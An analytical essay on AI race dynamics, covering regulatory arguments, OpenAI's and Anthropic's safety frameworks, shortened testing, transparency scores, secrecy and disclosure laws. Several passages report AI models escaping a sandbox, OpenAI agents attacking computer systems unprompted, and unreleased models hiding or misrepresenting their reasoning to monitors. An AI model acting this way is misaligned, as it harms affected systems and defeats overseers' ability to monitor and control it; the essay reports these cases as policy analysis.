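Critics of this language have long disputed the idea of a race. Homeland Security Newswire calls the belief that America must win at all costs wrong both as description and as policy. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts that countries compete but asks whether cutting safety rules would help any of them. He argues that the belief that it would, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," depends on three assumptions.

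The first is that a country that moves faster will gain a lasting lead. Abiri replies that capabilities spread too quickly for that, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. That figure is based on users' votes for the better of two chatbot answers, which may not reveal differences on harder tasks. The Institute for Progress later estimated that the best Chinese models were about six and a half months behind. How much that matters depends on what AI can do in six months. If AI soon speeds up AI research, a short lead could grow, and officials would have a better case for protecting it.

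The second assumption is that rules slow innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and claims that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD. That overstates the standards' role, since both companies also benefited from subsidies and cheaper batteries. The wider evidence on environmental rules is mixed, with small effects on trade but possibly larger ones on foreign investment. Abiri's doubt that safety rules must be a heavy burden is better supported than the suggestion that their benefits to companies usually outweigh the burden.

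The third claim is that deregulation makes a country more secure. Abiri's answer to this one is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on who is ahead. He argues that weaker rules would leave a country more exposed to cyber-attacks and misinformation in the near term. Later, models could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually developers might build AI that they can't control. An American model without safeguards could help terrorists attack an American city, and a lead over China would not prevent that. If every country cuts its rules because it expects the others to, all of them become less safe, which is why he calls the result "mutually assured deregulation".

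Officials could argue that loosening some rules would widen a developer's lead and give it more time for safety, which is a stronger argument than the one they usually make. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a developer that is far ahead can slow down and test. Making power stations easier to build could help in this way, because the developer would gain speed without giving up any tests. Looser privacy law could in principle do the same, although it probably adds little to a lead in general models. Cutting the tests themselves would defeat the purpose, since the lead was supposed to provide time for them.

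## Whether companies cut safety practice when competitors do

Much of what frontier developers do to prevent serious harm is voluntary, so they can do less of it without any government loosening a rule. A company can also shorten its tests without weakening its promises, or the reverse. Outsiders can read the promises much more easily than they can check the tests.

### Why companies may spend too little on safety

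*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) begins with the reasons any company has to make its products safe. Customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, accidents damage a company's reputation, and courts and regulators can make it pay.

These reasons are weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and some of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Askell and colleagues compare this second problem to faulty brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as the driver. Suppose a round of tests costs $10 million and removes a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $5 billion of damage. The tests are worth $50 million to society but only $5 million to a company that would pay for a tenth of the damage, so the company has no financial reason to run them.

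Competition gives companies another reason to skip safety tests, since a rival may win customers while the tests delay a launch. Even a company that would have to pay for all the damage its product caused might skip them. How much a delay hurts a company depends on the advantage of being first. The first company may lock in customers or secure scarce chips and researchers, but later ones can copy its research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage may be weak in AI, which would make a race to the bottom less likely.

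Drug companies also race to be first, and patients can't judge the safety of a new medicine any better than they can judge the safety of an AI model. But a company normally can't sell a new drug until a regulator has reviewed its trials, so skipping them would keep the drug off the market. Its rivals face the same requirement. AI companies don't need similar regulatory approval to release a frontier model in the United States or the EU.

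Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, believed that many AI companies would prefer to be more careful if others were too. They expected cooperation to be easier when companies trust one another and when a company loses little by being the only careful one.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes changes that the company made to its safety framework in April 2025. A model with "High" capability, meaning it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes, needs them during development too. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

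- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably than the rival's.

The clause makes the logic of a race to the bottom part of company policy, within limits. The last condition is relative, so if every developer had the same clause, the least careful one could lead the others to lower their standards, with each still slightly safer than the one below it. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. It could argue that a second unsafe model adds little danger once the first is available.

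If OpenAI keeps its promise to acknowledge any adjustment, outsiders will know when it uses the clause. No such acknowledgment is widely known. In August 2026, OpenAI cited the same framework when it slowed its training.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company pledged not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they did not. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge.

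Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason for weakening the company's promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on what rivals might do.

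In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. It had found it hard to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly on AI safety. Finally, some of the security it might eventually need was more than any single company could provide. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest of its security levels was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies, so even a company with no competitors would have had this problem.

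The timing is also suggestive. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it continued the work even though it relaxed the requirement.

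In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The change affects stronger safeguards it had expected to add later, such as protecting its model weights against theft by the most capable states. The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival, and the second widened this to cover any rival about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic has now moved from strict requirements that it could relax if rivals did less to looser ones that it will tighten if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

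Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought it was better for Anthropic to admit that a promise was unrealistic than to leave in place one it would not follow, and the old policy had given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

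The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them made later cooperation harder, both between companies and with governments. In a second post, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". His criticism matters because too little trust can keep companies racing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

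Anthropic had changed a safety promise before. In 2023 it had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs to test for, before it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards in May 2025 without having published those tests. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original promise.

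### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes some of the company's promises depend on its competitors. Version 3.4, from July, keeps the three commitments in version 3.0 and adds a general statement about other cases.

| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
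| It has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Any other case, including a close competitor with weak safeguards | "Strongly consider" a pause if it would make its models safer |

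The last row describes the race that people fear most, and in that case Anthropic promises only to consider a pause. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a developer's caution depends on the size of its lead. Anthropic says it was always free to pause and the added wording only clarifies this.

The two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Under version 3.4, a model reaches this level if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Steady progress does not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI. A developer could therefore depend heavily on AI to build its next model before either commitment applied.

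Anthropic may be near that point. In November 2026 the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The Financial Times reported the same month that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that part was the threshold for automated research, the promises to delay could now apply.

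### Shorter tests and late safety reports

The best evidence that competition has changed companies' conduct as well as their promises comes from reports about testing. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess new models, whereas testers had six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said some of the model's dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests.

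Other companies published their safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its first safety document for the model until weeks later. It explained the delay by saying the release had been experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one in August.

These cases fit the view that companies hurry to launch before their rivals, but they are weaker evidence that one company lowers its standards because another has. When xAI released Grok 4 without a report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it.

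Companies sometimes delay a launch for safety testing despite commercial pressure. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying out their own models and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the launch for more tests. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on a Bloomberg report. The extra testing lasted about as long as the entire GPT-4o test, which critics thought too short. Judging a company's safety testing therefore requires knowing what the testers did and whether they could stop the launch, as well as how many days they had.

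If several companies reported every few months what share of their computing power went to safety work, outsiders could see whether it fell when a rival pulled ahead. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for research and development had recently gone to safety work, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, citing The Washington Post. A single figure can't show whether the share is falling.

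### Companies that did more, and companies that slowed down

Safety frameworks have spread despite competition. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted one since Anthropic did, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within months of Anthropic. Some companies now also write frameworks to meet legal requirements, so later frameworks are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint.

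Anthropic has also done some of what it promised when it dropped the pledge to pause. It publishes regular risk reports, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on the limits of its internal monitoring. It also aimed to find ways around its own chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic built a testing system for this, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal in October, almost three months early, though Anthropic judged the result itself.

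OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI also had early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyber-attacks. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI said it "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet its standards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

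Anthropic followed in November. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reported. It also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic had gone public earlier that month and had a strong reason to impress investors with new products.

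These pauses are evidence against the idea that no company will slow down unless its rivals agree to. But they were short, and OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. The two leading companies also slowed within months of each other, and neither has yet had to hold back for long while a close rival overtook it.

Anthropic's new waiting period gives a rough idea of how far a company will go on safety without its competitors. Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic will wait 14 days, less than a quarter of the time he proposed. Amodei argued that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own.

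### Why Amodei thinks competing on safety is not enough

Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a careful company makes its rivals more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains how this can work through hiring. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He acknowledges that the approach works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

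In September 2026 Amodei concluded that companies also had to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had begun to speed up AI research, which could make systems improve faster than people could learn to control them. Second, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei feared that a more capable group could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

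Competition on safety spreads safeguards better than it slows development, because rivals can easily copy a published safety technique but lose time if they copy a delay. Amodei therefore proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries and their companies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies.

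Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed the proposal. Altman also promised to let in evaluators. Days earlier, he had told staff that OpenAI might slow down together with other developers, though some might refuse, Ghaffary and Metz report in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*. Company leaders were under pressure from their own employees, more than 1,000 of whom had signed a petition for a way to slow development.

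Companies give up little by publicly supporting rules that bind everyone, and the leading companies may also gain from such rules, as the leader did in the floor example. A chief executive's support for them is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than a delayed product, though this doesn't make the rules bad for safety.

In his November essay, Amodei set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for compulsory risk reports and independent evaluation. Amodei opposes a complete halt because he thinks AI can be built safely, would bring great benefits, and must not be built first by authoritarian countries. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

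In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports much of this but doubts that some of the duties would have any effect. A company such as xAI or Meta could write a risk report that technically complied with the law but revealed little. The major developers already test their models, so requiring tests would change little unless someone can block a release when the results are bad. The law would therefore need to specify who judges the tests and what happens when a model fails.

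### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that leave customers with less choice or higher prices. A company may delay a model on its own, but if two companies promise each other to delay, a court could treat the promise as illegal even if both wanted to prevent a disaster. An engineers' association once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

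Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on 18 September. They claimed that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

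An antitrust exemption has risks too, because companies could use safety talks to protect their profits or keep out smaller rivals. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could distinguish sharing test methods, which is less likely to harm customers, from agreeing on launch dates.

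Antitrust law also makes a voluntary agreement harder to enforce. In the model by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, promises to be careful worked because someone punished those who broke them. But companies that jointly refused to deal with a reckless rival could face an antitrust case. A law requiring every developer to wait 60 days would avoid both problems, since companies would not need to make promises to each other and the government would punish offenders.

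### Where the rivals are based

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's policy refer to competitors without naming any. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* names OpenAI, xAI and Google as Anthropic's main rivals. All three are American, as are the companies that shortened tests or published reports late. Altman also seems to see the pressure as domestic. He wrote in September that no American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026).

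Differences between national laws explain little of the pressure on companies to cut safety practice when competitors do. Anthropic would still have to worry about OpenAI's next launch if every country had the same privacy and ethics rules.

A foreign developer could still trigger OpenAI's clause, since the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. If a Chinese developer released a model that could help make biological weapons and had no effective safeguards, OpenAI could argue that its own safeguards now prevented less harm. In that case, it would matter whether China's safety rules covered that danger, not how strictly China protected personal data.

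A federal minimum safety standard would cover all four American companies, so none of them would have to fear that the others were skipping the required tests. But Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Foreign competition may therefore affect these companies more through their government's reluctance to impose rules on all of them than through their own fear of Chinese developers.

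## What outsiders can see of state and company projects

A government that refuses to regulate its own developers for fear of a foreign rival is guessing how strong that rival is and how carefully it works. Companies make the same guesses about one another. The accuracy of these guesses depends on what outsiders can see, and developers decide most of that.

### Scoring what companies disclose

The broadest measure of what outsiders can see is an annual index of what companies publish about their foundation models, which are general models that people adapt to many uses. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a question that a company either answers adequately or does not. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as training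 data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, but the two figures are hard to compare. The 2025 index added new indicators and required more useful answers to several old ones. It also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. The share of approached companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Those that agreed in 2024 published new information on about 17 indicators on average.

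Some companies became more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Mistral's transparency score fell from 55 to 18 and Meta's from 60 to 31, and that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

A company's rank does not follow the strictness of its home country's laws. The French company Mistral scored lower than the Chinese developers DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26). American companies received both the highest score (IBM, 95) and the two lowest (xAI and the image company Midjourney, 14 each). Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher on average, though Mistral also signed. A company's type of business seems to matter more. On the questions about data and computing power, the four companies that sell mainly to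 other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest, perhaps because business customers ask about these things before they buy.

A company can score high without being careful, because the index gives the same single point for publishing water use as for publishing tests of a model's risks. Most companies publish some risk tests, but Wan and colleagues found that they often say too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat them. The index also gives limited credit for letting anyone download a model, as DeepSeek and Alibaba do. Outsiders can test a downloaded model for dangerous capabilities more freely than one that runs only on its developer's servers, but they still can't see what data the developer used or which tests it skipped.

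The scores are also getting old. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated this December 2025 edition as the latest. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 among the models the edition covers. Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones.

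### Models that stay inside the company

The index covers the main models that companies offer to customers. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, that the two companies also have far more powerful unreleased models. Many employees no longer believe that anyone can release these models safely. The sources described models that were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. If that is right, even the developers cannot see everything they need to.

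Outsiders learn about unreleased models mainly from their successes and accidents. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased OpenAI models carried out the attack in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. These events show some of what the models can do, but not the limits of their abilities or what safeguards were in place before something went wrong.

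Mills relied on unnamed employees, and the most worried may have been the most willing to talk. But neither company disputed in its reply that it had stronger models in-house. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would stop criminals from using them directly, but outsiders would learn less, because developers publish most of their safety reports when they release a model. A company that used its best model only to build the next one could become much more capable without having to publish a report on either.

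### Weaknesses in encryption

Developers sometimes have good reason to keep a discovery secret. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no software update can simply remove them. They do not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

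The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods, since a full account could help attackers before everyone else had switched. They also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check their claim that they reported the weaknesses to the government promptly.

The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gave a fuller account. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had been discussing the matter privately with the companies since the summer. Google had also reported faster progress than expected, though less so than the other two. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly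 because officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused, and the joint statement does not mention a pause.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". In one case that became public, the government stopped Anthropic in June 2026 from offering its Mythos model to foreigners on national security grounds, then lifted the ban on 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

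If VandeHei is right, American developers work under stricter control than American law suggests. A European minister relying on published laws could conclude that American companies face no federal checks, and loosen European rules to match a freedom those companies don't have. But a secret check is a poor substitute for a minimum safety standard set by law, because outsiders can't tell which standard the NSA applies, whether it treats all companies alike, or whether it looks for dangers other than the cyber-attacks and code-breaking it specialises in.

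### Classified and military work

Governments disclose less about their own AI work than companies do. The Pentagon has named the eight companies whose AI it agreed to use on classified systems in 2026, but outsiders don't know what the models do there or how anyone tests them. The index includes a question about companies' five largest government contracts, but even a complete answer would give the price and the customer without describing the work.

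Public purchasing records reveal a little more. In 2021, researchers at CSET analysed 343 AI contracts that Chinese military bodies had awarded in 2020 and could describe much of what the armed forces were buying, such as software for drones and for analysing intelligence. But the contracts covered only unclassified purchases and did not show whether the products worked.

A state that wanted to build a frontier model in secret would have trouble hiding the data centre. Epoch AI estimated the power supply of Huawei's Horinger site from satellite images, and intelligence agencies have better images and other sources. Such estimates limit how large a project can get while staying hidden. They don't show whether a data centre is training a weapon-design model or answering customers' questions, and a government could also use part of a company's data centre without building anything new.

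Intelligence agencies may know much more than the public does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts think spying would quickly erase any country's lead in AI. A rival government could therefore know more about a developer's best model than the developer's own customers and legislators do. Such secrecy would shield the company from domestic criticism but would not preserve its lead over foreign rivals.

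### Could anyone count the projects today?

In 2020 McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, searched public sources for projects to build artificial general intelligence and counted 72 active ones in 37 countries. The institute's first survey, in 2017, had found 45, and part of the increase came from more thorough searching. They recorded details of each project, including its size, its country, any military connections and whether it worked on safety. For many projects they found no public information about safety.

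This method suited a field of university groups and small companies that wanted people to know about them. Nobody could use it the same way now, because many more companies say they are pursuing general intelligence, and a count based on stated aims would include hundreds that have no chance of building it. The few with enough computing power matter far more. Those that release models would be fairly easy to list, but the list would miss a classified project inside a government agency or a military version of a company's model.

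A count of projects would also be less informative now than in 2020, because one company may have a public model, a stronger one for selected customers and a third that only its staff can use, each with different safeguards. A useful survey would have to cover models rather than organisations, but companies do not publish lists of their unreleased models.

### How missing information misleads

A company that publishes nothing about safety may be careless or just secretive. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety practice, using public information and a questionnaire. The July 2026 edition covered nine companies, and NDTV reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the questionnaire. Mistral said the institute's approach did not suit the kind of models it develops. If any of the four ran thorough tests without publishing them, its grade would be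 too low.

A company's failure to publish safety reports is stronger evidence of carelessness where most careful companies publish them. In a group of five careful and five careless companies, if four of the careful ones and one of the careless ones publish reports, only one of the five silent companies is careful. If only two of the careful companies publish and none of the careless ones do, three of the eight silent companies are careful. China's regulators do not publish the security assessments that chatbots must pass before launch, so silence from a Chinese developer is weaker evidence of carelessness than silence from an American company whose main rivals all publish reports.

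Missing information can also make a company look better than it is. The public learned that OpenAI had shortened some of its tests when people who had worked on them talked to newspapers. A developer whose staff never spoke to reporters could shorten its tests in the same way and look more careful. Reporters find it much easier to interview engineers in San Francisco than in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, so American companies' shortcuts are more likely to become public. It is therefore risky to compare countries by counting reported scandals.

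Overestimating a rival's strength may be the most dangerous mistake. The United States overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes could photograph only part of the country, so analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build rather than how many they had built. Some forecasts reached 500 missiles within a few years.

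In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a promise to close this "missile gap". By September 1961, pictures from the new Corona satellites had brought the official estimate of Soviet launchers down to between 10 and 25, and later evidence suggests that there were only four. The United States already had dozens and still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles afterward. Correcting the estimate did not end the build-up that the fear had encouraged.

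Several causes of that error also exist in AI. Khrushchev gained from looking strong, and a company that wants investors does too. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, tended to give the highest estimates of Soviet strength, and American AI companies that want lighter rules have a similar reason to stress China's progress. But secrecy can also hide a rival's strength. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely.

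Better pictures solved the missile problem because satellites can photograph the launch sites that missiles need. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Each side could therefore believe that it was stronger and would win a war. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They base this on public evidence, which would look the same if China had a well-hidden project, but American policy that assumes such a project exists has the same weakness.

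In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that overestimates its rival takes fewer precautions. When enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. A leader that is ahead by 0.4 but thinks it is ahead by only 0.1 will therefore set its safety at 0.1 and accept a 90 per cent risk of disaster, although it could have won with a risk of 60 per cent. If it thinks its rival has drawn level, it will take no precautions.

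### When knowing less is safer

This might suggest that rivals should tell each other exactly how capable they are. But when Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases, they found that accurate information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters a lot compared with the advantage from cutting corners. With two teams and enmity e, each case leads to a different choice of safety level, which can never exceed 1:

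- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, both teams choose µ/(2e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(1 + e).
- If everyone knows both capabilities, the leader chooses its lead divided by e.

When enmity is 1 and maximum capability is 2, a team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. If it lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points. Winning is worth at most 1 to it, so it gains at most 0.05. But its AI also becomes 10 percentage points more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.05. Lowering safety therefore never leaves a team better off, and both teams choose complete safety.

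A weak team that knows its own capability skimps on safety. A team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of only 0.5, and it sometimes wins because its rival is even weaker. When both teams' capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races.

The table shows the average risk of disaster in this example and in one with less enmity and more to gain from cutting corners.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 |
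|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both examples, the race is safest when rivals know nothing, but in the second, full disclosure is safer than private knowledge. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explained why disclosure can make a race safer or more dangerous. Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little hope of catching up, but those that learn they are close may start cutting corners to win.

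Frontier developers can no longer be in the safest case, in which no developer knows how capable anyone's AI is, including its own. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to reality, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their models constantly and can study every model their competitors release. They could hide some results from one another, but they would still know their own. In the first example, going from full disclosure to private knowledge would reduce the risk only from 42 to 33 per cent.

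These results are about capability and do not justify secrecy about safety practice. A developer that can see its rival completing long tests has less reason to fear that the rival will overtake it by skipping them. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they would need for an agreement. Anthropic, for example, promises to match its competitors' risk reduction only if it has strong evidence of what they are doing.

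In practice the two kinds of information overlap. A company that reports new safeguards against automated AI research also reveals that its models are getting good at such research. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing its test procedures and safeguards in full while giving detailed results only to evaluators or a regulator.

### Disclosure laws and whistleblowers

Laws can require companies to disclose more than they would choose to. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally, including models they have not released. The public does not see these summaries, and companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they do publish. Such laws also rely on companies' own assessments, so a summary will omit any danger the developer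 never looked for.

Employees can reveal what a company does not disclose. SB 53's whistleblower protection mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage serious risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have less protection. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for reporting violations of the AI Act.

Even with legal protection, employees still have reasons to stay silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened former employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after reporters disclosed them. Staff at AI companies may still own a lot of stock, and a public warning could reduce its value. Those who do speak out know only part of what happens in a large company and may be wrong.

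### Evaluators inside companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can check its claims without waiting for a leak. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, almost the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

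In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on an agreed set of questions. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

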